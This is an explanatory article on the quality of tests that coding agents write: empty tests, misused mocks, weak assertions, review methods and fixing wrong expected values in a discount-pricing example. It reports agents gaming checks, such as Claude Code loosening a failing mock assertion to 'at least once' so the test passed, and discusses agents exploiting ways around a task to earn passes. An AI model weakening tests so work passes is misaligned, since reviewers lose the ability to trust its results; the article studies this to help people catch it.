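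Luo and colleagues therefore separate an unearned pass from a violation. They call a pass a violation only if the record shows that there was a way around the task, that the agent deliberately chose to use it (which need not be shown if the act is deceptive in itself), and that this affected the grade or was meant to. Otherwise the pass may still be worthless as evidence, but the fault lies with the test. The distinction takes judgement, and when two of the researchers labelled 39 runs as legitimate, unearned or violations, they agreed on 31.

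The remedy for a violation is to restrict what the agent can reach, and the remedy for a poor test is to fix the test. The agent should match the misspelled message in the test only if it also reports the misspelling, so that a person can check whether other software already depends on it.

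## Recognising tests that check nothing

Read-only test files stop an agent from weakening existing checks, but not from adding a new test that checks nothing. Such a test passes almost regardless of what the shop's `price` function does. It raises the number of passing tests, and often line coverage too, so neither figure reveals the problem.

### Five ways to write an empty test

Each test below passes on the faulty function from the first section, which charges 100 euros instead of 90 for an order of exactly 100. The simplest one has no assertion.

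```python
def test_discount():
    price(100)
```

If `test_discount` calls the discount function but never checks the result, it can fail only if the function crashes. Testing only for crashes can be useful for a program that has to open damaged files, but a reader who sees the name `test_discount` in a report will assume that the test checks the discount.

An assertion that a result merely exists is barely stricter.

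```python
def test_discount_result():
    assert price(100) is not None
```

This passes for 100, 90 and even -5. Checking that a result is a number, or that a list isn't empty, usually has the same weakness.

A test can also compute its expected value with the same formula as the code.

```python
def test_discount_formula():
    amount = 100
    expected = amount * 0.9 if amount > 100 else amount
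    assert price(amount) == expected
```

The test looks careful because it compares exact values, but it repeats the faulty condition `amount > 100` and so expects 100. Programmers call such a test tautological. Like a regression oracle, it can only detect later changes to the function. If the test instead gets its expected value from a helper function that `price` also calls, it will miss later mistakes in the helper too, because they change both sides of the comparison.

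The next test uses a mock, a stand-in for a real component, to replace the very function it is supposed to test.

```python
def test_discount_mocked():
    with patch("shop.price", return_value=90):
        assert shop.price(100) == 90
```

The `patch` line swaps `price` for a mock that always returns 90, and the assertion then confirms that the mock returns 90. The real function never runs, so the test passes whatever code the function contains. Here the mock is next to the assertion, but in a larger project it may be in a shared setup file, and then the test looks normal.

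A test of something else, such as the layout of a receipt, can legitimately replace `price` as long as other tests cover the real function.

The last form checks only that the code called a mock. Suppose the shop's `checkout` function passes the price to the bank.

```python
def checkout(amount, bank):
    bank.charge(price(amount))

def test_checkout():
    bank = Mock()
    checkout(100, bank)
    bank.charge.assert_called_once()
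```

The customer pays 100 euros instead of 90, but the test passes because the code charged something. Changing the last line to `bank.charge.assert_called_once_with(90)` makes the test fail on the faulty function.

### What mocks are for

Mocking the bank is the right choice in that test because a real payment costs money and takes time, and the bank's server may be down when the tests run. Mocking also suits other components that are slow, paid or unpredictable, including the clock if a discount applies only in December. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which 83% of tests with mocks used them because the real component was hard to set up, unreliable or unavailable.

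A mock can also create situations that a real component rarely produces on demand. Ning and colleagues give the example of a payment function that may retry only after a timeout, with at most three attempts in total. The mock bank times out on the first call and approves the second. Correct code stops there, but a faulty version makes a third call even though the bank has already approved the payment. Both versions report success, so an assertion on the result passes for both. Only the assertion that the bank received exactly two calls catches the fault.

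A mock returns whatever the test's author told it to return, and the author's understanding of the real component may be wrong or out of date. Suppose the shop has repaired `price`, and the bank then updates its software to take amounts in cents. The real `charge(90)` now collects 90 cents, but the test with `assert_called_once_with(90)` still passes because the mock accepts any number. If the bank had renamed `charge`, a plain Python mock would still accept the old name. Python's `create_autospec` builds a mock from the real component's signature, which catches a renamed function or a missing argument but not a change of units.

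Ning and colleagues tested how well six models and three coding agents write mocks. They took 59 Java tests from open-source projects, adding checks to most of them, and wrote 106 Python test suites for functions in other open-source projects. They then removed the mocks, the mocks' responses and the assertions about calls to them, and had the models and agents fill in the missing parts in the resulting 165 tasks. The agents could run the tests but not the real components, which the researchers had removed. The hardest part of a response was its value, because the code under test shows which component it calls but not what that component returns. In one task from a trading library, the reference mock returned realistic numbers with some missing values, while an agent's mock returned only 1s.

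All three agents ran on DeepSeek-v4-pro, so the researchers could compare them with that model working alone in a single attempt. To see what the finished tests could detect, they seeded faults into the way the code uses its components: a repeated call, a missing call, a forbidden call, a wrong argument or two calls in the wrong order. They kept only faults that the reference tests caught through assertions on mocks.

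| | Java: tests that pass | Java: faults caught | Python: tests that pass | Python: faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek alone | 44.1% | 68.9% | 86.5% | 97.5% |
| Claude Code | 71.2% | 70.7% | 79.2% | 89.8% |
| mini-SWE-agent | 88.7% | 64.2% | 96.0% | 69.9% |
| OpenCode | 83.1% | 60.0% | 82.8% | 81.9% |

Being able to run the tests helped the agents produce more passing Java tests, but those tests mostly caught no more faults than tests from the model alone, and the agents' Python tests caught fewer. The Java comparison is a little unfair to the agents, since only passing suites were scored, and the agents' passing suites probably cover harder tasks that the model alone had failed.

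Ning and colleagues found that one reason agents write such tests is that they loosen assertions that fail. In a task from Zipkin, a tool for tracing requests between services, the correct code asks for a version number exactly twice. Claude Code first asserted that there would be one call, and the test failed. It then changed the assertion to "at least once", which would also pass if the code made two hundred calls. Among the agents' passing suites with errors, 67% of the Java ones and 82% of the Python ones had a missing or loosened assertion about a mock. The figures come from comparison with reference tests, so a different but equally sensible way of testing also counts as an error.

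### Do agents mock too much?

Hora and Robbes (2026) studied how often agents add mocks in real projects in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* They analysed about 1.25 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 Python, JavaScript and TypeScript repositories, all with a configuration file for Claude Code, Copilot or Cursor. They attributed a commit to an agent if it listed one as author or co-author. They checked 500 of these attributions by hand and found no mistakes.

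A script detected mocks by searching the test files in each commit for new names containing words such as "mock", "stub", "fake", "spy" or "dummy", and for Python's patching commands. The researchers checked 100 detections by hand, and 94 were correct. By this measure, 36% of the agents' commits that changed tests added mocks (3,934 of 11,035), compared with 26% of other commits that changed tests (40,966 of 158,326).

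Agents mocked more often, but the study doesn't show that this did harm. The script counts a sensible mock of a bank the same way as a mock of `price` in the test for `price`, and nobody checked whether the tests with mocks missed more faults. The comparison also doesn't adjust for commit size, and a large commit is more likely to contain at least one mock. But some developers probably don't credit their agents, which would put agent work among the other commits and make the gap look smaller than it is.

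The difference is also smaller within individual projects. In the 282 repositories with 10 to 49 agent commits, the median share of test commits that added mocks was 27% for agents and 24% for everyone else, which the researchers call a negligible difference. In the 179 repositories with at least 50 agent commits, the shares were 36% and 28%, which they call a small effect. Part of the overall gap may therefore reflect the kind of project that uses agents.

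Many projects give their agents written instructions, and Hora and Robbes recommend including rules about mocks. They found about 112,000 files on GitHub with instructions for Claude Code, of which some 102,000 mentioned tests and 13,000 mentioned mocks. They leave the question of whether such rules work to future research, and their examples are only suggestive. The instructions of browser-use, a tool that lets models operate a web browser, include the line "Never mock anything in tests, always use real objects!!", with an exception for the language model itself. Agents added mocks in only five commits there, two of which don't seem to fall under the exception. The home-automation project Home Assistant tells agents to mock outside services, and 61 of its agents' 87 test commits added mocks, but the two projects may simply have different needs.

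A short rule costs little even if nobody has measured its effect. For the shop it could read:

```
Mock only components that are slow, paid, random or outside our control.
Never mock the function that the test is about.
Check what the mock received, not just that it was called.
```

### How many agent-written tests have a real assertion

In *All Smoke, No Alarm*, Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim (2026) examined the assertions themselves in 33,596 pull requests (proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or decline) from 2,807 GitHub repositories. OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code made the pull requests between December 2024 and July 2025. The researchers combined all of a pull request's changes to one test file into a single patch, which gave them 86,156 patches. A script then searched the added lines for the assertion patterns of common testing tools and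 sorted each patch into one of eight categories. The shop examples are not from the paper.

| Category | Strength | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| No assertion | weak | `price(100)` |
| Result exists | weak | `assert price(100) is not None` |
| True-or-false check with no value compared | weak | `assert qualifies(100)` |
| Only calls to mocks | weak | `bank.charge.assert_called_once()` |
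| Only a comparison with a stored file | weak | the receipt matches the saved receipt |
| Value equality or comparison | strong | `assert price(100) == 90` |
| Error, type or containment | strong | `price(-5)` raises an error |
| At least two different strong kinds | strong | both of the previous examples |

By this count, 80.2% of the patches were weak. Another 11.3% compared values, 5.7% combined strong kinds of check, and the remaining 2.8% checked errors, types or containment. Two of the researchers also labelled 384 patches by hand, and the script's category matched theirs for 86.7% of them.

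The 80.2% overstates the problem, because the script checks only the lines that a patch adds. If an agent adds a line of setup to a test file that already has ten good assertions, the patch counts as weak because it adds no assertion, although the file is as good as before. New files avoid this error because the patch contains all their content. Among new files, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. Codex made 65% of the pull requests, so the overall figure mostly describes Codex in mid-2025, and newer versions may do better or worse.

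A "strong" label doesn't mean that the test is good. The script would accept `price(100) == 100`, the test that repeats the code's formula and the test that mocks `price`, because all three compare values. It would also label some good tests weak, such as a check against a stored receipt with the right total, or `assert_called_once_with(90)`. When the researchers counted mock checks and stored files as strong, the weak share changed by less than a percentage point, so nearly all the weak patches had no assertion or checked only that something existed or was true.

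The share of patches with strong assertions also varied by task: 18.2% when the pull request added a feature, 25.6% when it fixed a bug and 24.9% when it was about tests. Banik and colleagues suggest asking for tests as a separate goal instead of as part of a feature. The gap is small and they didn't compare different instructions for the same task, so the benefit is uncertain.

### Three checks that take a few minutes

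A script that looks for assertions can't distinguish a useful comparison from one that checks nothing, but a developer can by breaking the code on purpose, replacing the mock with the real component, or asking where the expected value came from. The table shows the result of each check on the examples above. Two more rows cover the bank that switched to cents and the case, described in the section on tests written after the code, where the expected value is specific but wrong.

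| Test | Break the code | Use the real component | Ask where the value came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assertion | exposed | no mock | exposed |
| `is not None` | exposed | no mock | exposed |
| Same formula as the code | looks fine | no mock | exposed |
| Mock of `price` itself | exposed | exposed | looks fine |
| Mock was called | exposed | exposed if someone reads the amount | exposed |
| `price(100) == 100` | looks fine | no mock | exposed |
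| Bank mock that expects euros | looks fine | exposed | looks fine |

Breaking the code is the quickest of the three. The developer commits the current work, puts `return 0` on the first line of `price`, runs the tests, and restores the file.

```
git commit -am "before breaking price"
# add "return 0" as the first line of price()
pytest -v test_price.py    # tests that still pass don't check the price
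git restore shop.py
```

When `price` is changed to return 0, the test that mocks `price` still passes. So does the test that checks `price(100) is not None`, because 0 isn't `None`. The formula test fails because it still calculates 100 itself. This failure shows only that the test reacts to the code, and its expected value can still be wrong.

The test's input also matters. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark of agents' work beyond fixing bugs, describes tests that GPT-5.4 wrote for a function that processes incoming email in paperless-ngx, a program that archives documents. The model chose a case in which the program had already seen every message, so the function had nothing to do. The model's tests asserted that the result was 0, that the program had made no calls, and that both messages were still there. When the benchmark replaced the whole function with `return 0`, all three assertions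 still passed. The reference tests failed because they used messages that the function had to mark as read, delete or move. In the shop, `price(0) == 0` has the same weakness. The benchmark repeatedly found that leading models' tests covered a lot of the code but had weak assertions.

Smaller changes to the code can show what a whole suite misses. If someone changes the repaired function's `>=` back to `>` and everything passes, no test checks the 100-euro order. The tests still check something, but they miss this fault. Mutation testing tools make such changes automatically, and the mutation score is the share of them that the tests catch.

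By such measures, agents' tests don't come out worse than people's. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) reports the following figures.

| | Claude | Cursor | Codex | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests written | 503 | 210 | 58 | 752 |
| Line coverage | 90.5% | 87.5% | 75.5% | 73.0% |
| Mutation score | 75.2% | 64.7% | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Vacuous tests | 13.8% | 13.7% | 7.9% | 13.6% |

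The paper also lists each group's "stub sensitivity". This and the vacuous share always add up to 100%, so a vacuous test is probably one that still passes after a stub replaces the real code. The agents' rate of vacuous tests didn't differ clearly from the people's, since the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero.

*The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored Tests* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion. It reports almost identical mutation scores for a program called Extractor and a similarly sized part of Django. AI agents also rated the tests' design. They found weak assertions, and assertions that didn't check what the test's name or description claimed, in all three collections of tests. These were somewhat more common in Extractor.

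These results show that people write empty tests too, so it makes sense to check tests from both people and agents. They don't contradict Banik and colleagues, who counted assertion patterns in everyday pull requests from 2024 and 2025, when writing tests was often a side task.

Even tests that react to broken code may add little to a project that already has good ones. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) seeded 1,962 faults into code that agents had changed while working on SWE-bench Verified. Only 5.2% of the faults were caught by the agents' tests but missed by both the project's original suite and the benchmark's tests. In ordinary work the agents' tests would probably contribute more, because a developer doesn't have the benchmark's tests.

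Replacing a mock with the real component takes more effort. If the component is another function in the same project, deleting the `patch` line is enough. The mocked discount test then calls the real `price(100)`, gets 100 instead of the 90 it expects, and reveals the fault. For the bank, the developer can check the amount that arrives in a test account, if the bank offers one. That is too slow for every run, but doing it daily and whenever the bank announces a new version would catch the switch to cents. A project can also save a real response and compare the mock's answer with it from time to time.

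The last check is to ask the agent which sentence in the requirements supports each expected value, as the section on deriving expected results recommends. For the formula test and `price(100) == 100`, the agent can only point to the code. A test with no assertion has no expected value to ask about. The test that mocks `price` passes this check because its expected value, 90, is the right price, but deliberately breaking the code exposes it. A developer with time for only two checks should therefore use these two, which together expose every test in the table except the one with the outdated bank.

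## Reviewing agent-written tests by hand

Breaking the code on purpose exposes most empty tests, but it can't show that the expected value in `price(100) == 100` is wrong. A reviewer has to compare that value with the requirement. Reviewers often receive the new code together with a whole set of passing tests, and the order in which they read the material affects what they are likely to notice.

### A reading order

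1. Read the requirement and write down the result it demands for a few inputs, including one on each side of every limit it mentions. Note what it leaves open.
2. Keep the code closed and compare each expected value in the tests with the requirement.
3. Look at every existing test that the agent edited, skipped or deleted, and find the sentence that justifies the change.
4. Check what each mock replaces and what the test checks about the calls to it.
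5. Go back to the list from step 1 and note which inputs no test covers.

Only then does the reviewer open the code, to look for special-casing and for branches that suggest further inputs.

Expected values come early because no tool can check them. *Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a review of 178 publications, also recommends that someone check expected outputs against specifications or developer feedback. To avoid simply nodding at the agent's number, a reviewer can hide it:

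```
sed -E 's/== .*/== ?/' test_price.py
```

A reviewer can work from a printout of the test file with the expected values hidden, as in `assert price(100) == ?`, and fill in the blanks before looking at the original. This method works only for comparisons that fit on one line.

Edited tests need a separate review step because they require more knowledge than new ones. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) describes adding a test as largely self-contained, whereas changing or deleting one requires understanding what it checked and why that should change.

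### Five tests for the discount

Suppose the shop introduces its discount this week. An agent submits the faulty function, which uses `>`, and the following changes to the test file. All five tests pass.

```diff
+def test_small_order():
+    assert price(50) == 50
+
+def test_order_at_threshold():
+    assert price(100) == 100
+
 def test_large_order():
-    assert price(150) == 150
+    assert price(150) == 135
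+
+def test_cents():
+    assert round(price(109.99), 2) == 98.99
+
+def test_checkout_charges_customer():
+    bank = Mock()
+    checkout(200, bank)
+    bank.charge.assert_called_once()
```

From the requirement "orders of 100 euros or more get 10% off", the reviewer writes down the expected totals: 50 euros for an order of 50, 99.50 for 99.50, 90 for 100 and 135 for 150. The requirement doesn't specify how the shop rounds or whether shipping counts towards the 100 euros.

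| Test | Result from the requirement | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| `price(50) == 50` | 50 | keep |
| `price(100) == 100` | 90 | correct the value to 90 |
| `price(150) == 135`, previously 150 | 135 | keep, since the new discount justifies the edit |
| `round(price(109.99), 2) == 98.99` | 98.99 or 99.00 | hold until the shop decides |
| the bank received one charge | one charge of 180 | tighten to `assert_called_once_with(180)` |

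Two of the five tests survive unchanged. The test with cents has a problem besides the open question. It rounds the result itself, so it passes even though the function returns 98.991, an amount the shop can't charge. In step 5, the reviewer notices that no test covers an order just below 100 and adds `price(99.50) == 99.50`.

With one test on hold and one added, the suite again runs five tests. Four pass, and `price(100) == 90` fails because the function returns 100, so the reviewer has found the fault without reading the code.

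### How well people judge expected values

The requirement in this example is one sentence that determines the value that matters. People do worse when they have to judge unfamiliar code against ordinary comments. Honfi and Micskei (2017), in *Classifying the Correctness of Generated White-Box Tests*, gave 54 graduate students 15 tests each to mark as correct or wrong. The IntelliTest tool had generated the tests from code with three planted faults and copied the code's output into the assertions, so some tests enforced a fault. The students had each method's comment as a specification, and they could read the code, run the tests and step through them.

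One group worked on NBitcoin, a library for Bitcoin payments, and the other on Math.NET Numerics, a library for mathematical calculations.

| | NBitcoin (30 students) | Math.NET (24 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Fault-enforcing tests marked as wrong | 76.7% | 59.7% |
| Correct tests marked as correct | 80.0% | 77.1% |
| Average time per test | 147 seconds | 114 seconds |

Only two of the 54 students judged all 15 tests correctly. Averaged over both groups, the students caught about 69% of the fault-enforcing tests and accepted about 79% of the correct ones.

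If 10 out of 100 tests enforce a fault, a reviewer with rates like these would reject 7 of those 10, but also 19 of the 90 correct tests. Of the 74 accepted tests, 3 would be wrong, so the share of wrong tests would fall from 10% to about 4%. However, the review would take more than three hours at two minutes per test, and roughly three quarters of the 26 rejected tests would be correct.

The students had particular trouble when the specification didn't cover a case. Math.NET can compute factorials only up to 170, and its documentation says that larger numbers overflow but not what happens then. The library correctly returns infinity for 171, but many students marked that test as wrong, probably because they expected an error. Another test required faulty behavior from the code that counts combinations, which had an incomplete check for impossible inputs. The comment didn't mention the check,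 although it follows from the mathematical definition. In the exit survey, one student said that unspecified cases, such as comparisons with an empty value, were hard to decide. This is a good reason to write down open questions in step 1, since a reviewer who has to mark every test as right or wrong will guess.

More experience didn't clearly help students judge tests. Those with one to two years of industry experience accepted a smaller share of the correct tests (73%) than those with less than six months (84%), and years of programming made no significant difference. The analysis was exploratory and the groups were small, so this is weak evidence that experience hurts.

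The students were also judging code they had never seen, and the generated tests were hard to read, with variables called `assetMoney`, `assetMoney1` and `assetMoney2`. Agents usually write clearer tests. However, a name like `test_order_at_threshold` may make a plausible but wrong value more convincing, because it suggests that someone has thought about the threshold.

Reviewers can also infer the intention from the code, just as models do. A reviewer who opens `price` before the test reads `if amount > 100`, concludes that the discount applies above 100, and then finds that the test agrees. Honfi and Micskei's students had the code available throughout, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have done better without it. The advice to keep the code closed rests on experiments with language models by Konstantinou and colleagues, and on the assumption that code influences people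 in the same way. Following it takes almost no effort, so it is reasonable even without a direct test.

People also miss wrong expected results when they write tests with a model's help. In *Unit Testing Past vs. Present* (2025), 31 participants with such help wrote 1,780 tests. The researchers ran these tests on a version of the program without the planted defects and inspected 158 failing tests by hand. Nearly all were false alarms, so roughly one in eleven of the participants' tests rejected correct code.

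### How much attention tests get

All this assumes that reviewers read the tests. In 2018, Spadini and colleagues examined more than 300,000 code reviews from three large open-source projects and found that test files contained defects about as often as other files, but reviewers discussed them much less. In interviews, 12 developers blamed time pressure, missing context and tools that made it awkward to move between a test and the code it tests.

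In *Test Code Review in the Era of GitHub Actions*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) repeated the study on six GitHub projects, including the data-analysis library Pandas and the code editor VSCode. They analysed 68,892 pull requests with at least one reviewer comment.

| Pull request changes | Production files with comments | Test files with comments |
|---|---|---|
| both kinds of file | 35.9% | 26.7% |
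| only one kind | 39.3% | 38.1% |

Reviewers gave tests almost as much attention as other code when the tests were submitted alone, but noticeably less when the two were submitted together. Agents usually submit them together, so asking an agent to put its tests in a separate pull request might get the tests a more careful review. The table doesn't prove this, because projects and contributors that submit tests separately may differ in other ways.

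Sun and colleagues sorted a sample of 770 comments on tests. Of these, 54.8% suggested improvements to tests that already worked, such as better names or less repetition, and only 5.5% concerned defects in the test, so most comments were not about wrong expectations.

When a pull request contained both test and production files, 74% of the reviewers' first comments were on the production code. This share rose with the amount of production code changed. Reviewers thus normally read the code first, contrary to the order recommended above.

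Automatic test runs may lead reviewers to pay less attention to tests. In Pandas and in Spark, a large-scale data processing system, reviewers commented on a smaller share of test files after the project adopted GitHub Actions, a service that can run tests on every proposed change. Sun and colleagues suspect that a passing run makes people trust the tests. However, projects varied widely, and they found no significant shift across all six. In VSCode, only 236 of 24,796 comments were on test files.

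Comments are also an imperfect measure of reading, because a reviewer who finds nothing wrong may not comment. Most of these reviews took place before coding agents were common, so they are better evidence of the habits reviewers brought to agents' work than of how reviewers treat it now.

### What merge rates show

The study by Banik and colleagues that supplied the previous section's categories of weak and strong assertions also recorded how often maintainers merged agents' pull requests. They merged 72.6% of those whose tests were all weak, but only 59.7% of those with several kinds of strong assertion in one test file, so they appear to have penalized better tests.

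The pull requests in this comparison differ in more than their tests, though. Those with several kinds of strong assertion added 4.2 times as much code and went to repositories with 3.8 times as many stars (GitHub's measure of popularity). Large changes to popular projects are harder to get accepted, whatever their tests look like.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can reverse a result.

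| Tests in the pull request | Share that are small changes | Small changes merged | Large changes merged | All merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak only | 75% | 80% | 50% | 72.5% |
| Several strong kinds | 15% | 84% | 56% | 60.2% |

Maintainers accept pull requests with strong assertions at a higher rate than other pull requests, among both small and large changes. But most pull requests with strong assertions are large, and maintainers accept large changes less often, so the overall acceptance rate for pull requests with strong assertions is lower.

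Banik and colleagues addressed this with a regression that estimates the effect of strong assertions while holding constant the agent, the size of the change, the repository's popularity, the type of task and the programming language. They report the result as an odds ratio. The odds are the number of merged pull requests for each unmerged one, so 72.6% corresponds to odds of 2.65 and 59.7% to odds of 1.48. The ratio is 0.56 before adjustment and 1.28 in favour of strong assertions after it. At the adjusted ratio, if a pull request with weak tests has an even chance of being merged, a comparable one with several kinds of strong assertion has a chance of about 56%.

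Pull requests with strong assertions were also merged more often when compared within a single agent. Maintainers merged 62% of Claude Code's pull requests with several kinds of strong assertion and 52% of those with weak assertions. For Copilot, the figures were 49% and 44%.

Neither the raw figure nor the adjusted one shows that reviewers can spot a wrong expected value. A wrong assertion such as `price(100) == 100` still counts as strong, so merging it would raise the merge rate for strong tests. Maintainers may also respond to something other than the assertions. *VeeReview* (2026) cites earlier studies in which the presence of tests, the description and the contributor's history influenced acceptance. A careful developer may ask the agent for better tests and also write a better description, and the regression does not measure that.

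Pull requests with several strong kinds of assertion also received 2.4 times as many reviews and comments. The difference remained when Banik and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size, at 1.7 times for small ones and 2.5 times for large ones. Strong assertions may give reviewers more to discuss, or reviewers may have asked for better tests that the agent then added. The second explanation is possible because the study combined all the changes made to a test file during the review. To find out whether reviewers notice wrong oracles, someone would have to plant wrong expected values in realistic pull requests and count how many reviewers object.

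### Approving single examples

A reviewer can also check expected results without reading any test code. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, a tool in which a language model proposes tests along with code. The user judges whether the proposed tests match what they want, which makes the request more precise. *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024) developed this into a workflow for Python developers evaluating AI-generated code.

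In the shop, an agent could put the question like this:

```
An order of exactly 100 euros costs 100 euros. Correct? (yes / no / don't know)
```

The owner can answer in seconds without knowing Python. If the agent has several versions of the function, it can also discard all those that conflict with the answer.

The choice of example matters as much here as it does for tests. In the first section, the orders of 50 and 150 left a hundred possible programs, and the order of 100 ruled out half of them. Since n yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2ⁿ programs, finding the right one among a hundred would take up to seven questions without any hint. Someone who has read the requirement needs to check only the orders of 99 and 100.

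An agent can find useful questions to ask by looking for inputs on which its candidate programs give different results. This won't reveal a misreading that all the candidates share, so the agent should also ask about every limit in the requirement.

Hand review suits rules a person can check in their head. It works less well when the output is a long report or depends on many earlier steps. A user who has approved twenty correct examples in a row will also probably read the next one less carefully.

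### Reviewing claims and evidence

The volume of agents' tests limits every method that involves reading them one by one. In *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests*, Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) compared tests written by Gemini 2.5 Flash and by people for 52 Python tasks. The model's tests averaged 31.0 lines and 5.5 assertions, while the people's averaged 9.6 lines and 3.2 assertions. Dividing the averages gives 5.6 lines per assertion for the model and 3.0 for people, so a reviewer of the model's tests has more assertions to check and more code to read for each one.

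Sion and April argue that line-by-line review can't keep up with agents and that people should review the evidence about the code instead. They propose a document called a Verification Contract, which lists what someone must demonstrate before a release. For each requirement it contains guarantees, which are claims that a test could prove false, and the kind of evidence each guarantee needs. An agent may draft it, but a person approves it before any code exists, so the code can't influence it. For the discount, it might look like this:

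```
REQ-1  Orders of 100 euros or more get 10% off.
  G1  An order of exactly 100 euros costs 90.
  G2  An order below 100 euros costs its full price.
  G3  Checkout charges the customer the discounted price.
Evidence
  exact tests at 99.50, 100 and 150
  every small change to the comparison makes a test fail
  one payment to the bank's test account
Open questions
  Does shipping count towards the 100 euros?
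  Does a price of 98.991 become 98.99 or 99.00?
```

The reviewer reads about a dozen lines, and an error such as "an order above 100 euros" would appear directly below the sentence it contradicts. The contract's length depends on the number of requirements and risks, not the amount of code.

After testing, the reviewer receives an assurance report. It lists each requirement's status (verified, partially verified, violated or not verified), the evidence for that status, and whatever the tests didn't cover. For the faulty function, G1 would appear as violated, with `price(100)` returning 100 as the counterexample. Sion and April leave out an overall score because nobody knows how to combine such different kinds of evidence into one number. The report ends with a recommendation, and a person makes the final decision.

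This division fits what developers already want to keep for themselves. In the survey behind *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, 73% of the agent users who answered assigned the decision about what counts as evidence mainly or entirely to the human, and 86% did so for the final judgement that a change is ready to ship. They were more willing to share the review of a change for gaps and problems, which 36% assigned mainly to the human, 36% mainly to the agent and 28% to both equally. The sample isn't representative, and 63% of all the survey's respondents who named a country worked in Germany.

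A person should make the final decision because a simple automatic rule does badly. In an experiment with three small services, Sion and April tested a rule that blocked a release whenever any test failed. All 15 final programs were correct, so every block was a mistake. The builder's own tests blocked none of the programs, and the table shows how many the separate verifiers' tests blocked.

| Tests by | As first run | With the harness defect corrected | Counting only tests that the reference version passes |
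|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh Sonnet, specification only | 13 | 6 | 0 |
| Fresh Sonnet, specification and code | 11 | 6 | 0 |
| Fresh Sonnet, specification then code | 14 | 8 | 2 |
| GPT-5.5, specification then code | 4 | 0 | 0 |

More than half of the mistaken blocks in the first column (22 of 42) came from the harness defect that the section on choosing a tester describes. Most of the others came from false oracles. These were rare, but one is enough to block a release. If each of n tests independently has a probability f of rejecting correct code, then

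P(block) = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1%, a suite of 50 tests blocks a correct program 39% of the time, and a suite of 100 tests blocks it 63% of the time. Adding more independent tests therefore makes an automatic gate less usable unless somebody removes the false oracles.

The last two blocks came from the false oracles about passwords that the system can't encode. The reference version happened to accept such passwords, so even a comparison with correct code didn't expose these tests.

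A reviewer who sees only "blocked" has to investigate from scratch. Sion and April suggest that the report also show which tests the builder disputes and why. In the run where the builder recognised the harness defect, a person could have settled the matter by reading one sentence. None of the mistaken blocks led a builder to break its program.

The experiment couldn't measure how often the gate would stop a faulty program, because none of the programs were faulty. The verifiers worked directly from the specifications, without contracts or reports, and Sion and April leave a user study of the reports to future work. It is therefore unknown whether people make better release decisions with a contract than by reading tests.

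A contract can also leave things out. Sion and April's example leaves open whether an administrator may read every user's documents, and no builder or verifier in the experiment raised the question. A "verified" status also depends on tests that the reviewer hasn't read. If the test behind G1 expects 100, the report will mark G1 as verified even though the price is wrong. The reviewer should therefore open the few tests that check each limit in the requirement. In the shop, those are the tests at 99.50 and 100 euros, which take a minute to check against the sentence on the ticket.

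## Handling wrong expectations already merged into the test suite

Suppose no reviewer opened the test at 100 euros, and the shop merged `price(100) == 100` together with the faulty function. Months later a customer complains, and an agent changes `>` to `>=`. The suite had passed every day until then, and now it fails:

```
FAILED test_price.py::test_order_at_threshold - assert 90 == 100
```

A correct fix has produced the same test failure message that a new bug would, so someone has to decide whether the test or the fix is wrong.

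### Deciding between the test and the fix

Developers usually suspect the code first, generally with good reason. Labuschagne, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2017) looked for the cause of each test failure in the build histories of 61 open-source projects. Excluding tests that fail at random, 74% of the failures came from a bug in the program and 26% from an incorrect or outdated test.

The odds can be very different for generated tests. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe a system that writes tests for a proposed code change and looks for ones that pass before the change and fail after it. Such a failure may reveal a bug, or it may only show that the change did what its author wanted. The team asked 41 engineers by short chat message whether the new behaviour was intended, and eight of the failures turned out to be real bugs, four of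 them serious. The figures from the two studies aren't strictly comparable, because Meta's system looks for failures on purpose. But they suggest that a test's history should affect how much people trust it, so the procedure starts with that history.

1. Find out where the expected value came from. The first command below lists the changes that added or removed the assertion, and the second shows which files one of them touched.

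```
git log --oneline -S "price(100) == 100" -- test_price.py
git show --stat 4f1c2ab
```

2. Look for a requirement that supports either value.
3. Ask who relies on the old behaviour.
4. Correct the test or revert the fix.
5. Record the reason in the commit message.

In the shop, the first step leads to a commit in which an agent added the function and the test together. The 100 is then probably the function's own output (see the section on tests written after the code), so it isn't evidence of what the shop wanted. A value can also come from the model's memory of similar programs. *Evaluating LLM-Based Test Generation Under Software Evolution* (2026) changed the behaviour of existing programs and had models write tests for the changed versions. Many of the tests still checked for the original behaviour. The researchers counted a test as doing so only if it ran the changed code, failed on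 the new version and passed on the old one.

The second step settles most cases. The requirement "orders of 100 euros or more get 10% off" supports 90, and nothing supports 100.

The third step is easy to skip. In *Characterization Testing*, the programmer Michael Feathers recalls fixing a bug early in his career, after which users complained because they had depended on the old behaviour. In the shop, the accounting program might recalculate every total with its own copy of the faulty rule and reject an invoice for 90 euros. The right price is still 90 euros, but the accounting program affects when the fix can go live.

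| What the search turns up | What to do |
|---|---|
| The requirement gives 90, and nobody relies on 100 | keep the fix and change the 100 in the test to 90 |
| The requirement gives 90, but accounting relies on 100 | the owner decides when to release the fix, and until then the bug stays on record as known |
| The shop has since decided to discount only orders above 100 | revert the fix, since the test is right |
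| No source supports either value | hold the fix until someone who can decide has answered |

An article in the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's gives a similar list for tests that a tool generated from existing code. It recommends deleting only tests that no longer check anything useful. That doesn't apply here, because an order of exactly 100 euros is the most useful input in the suite and only its expected value is wrong.

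The commit message can be short:

```
Expect 90 instead of 100 for a 100-euro order

The old value came in with the faulty ">" (4f1c2ab) and matched its output.
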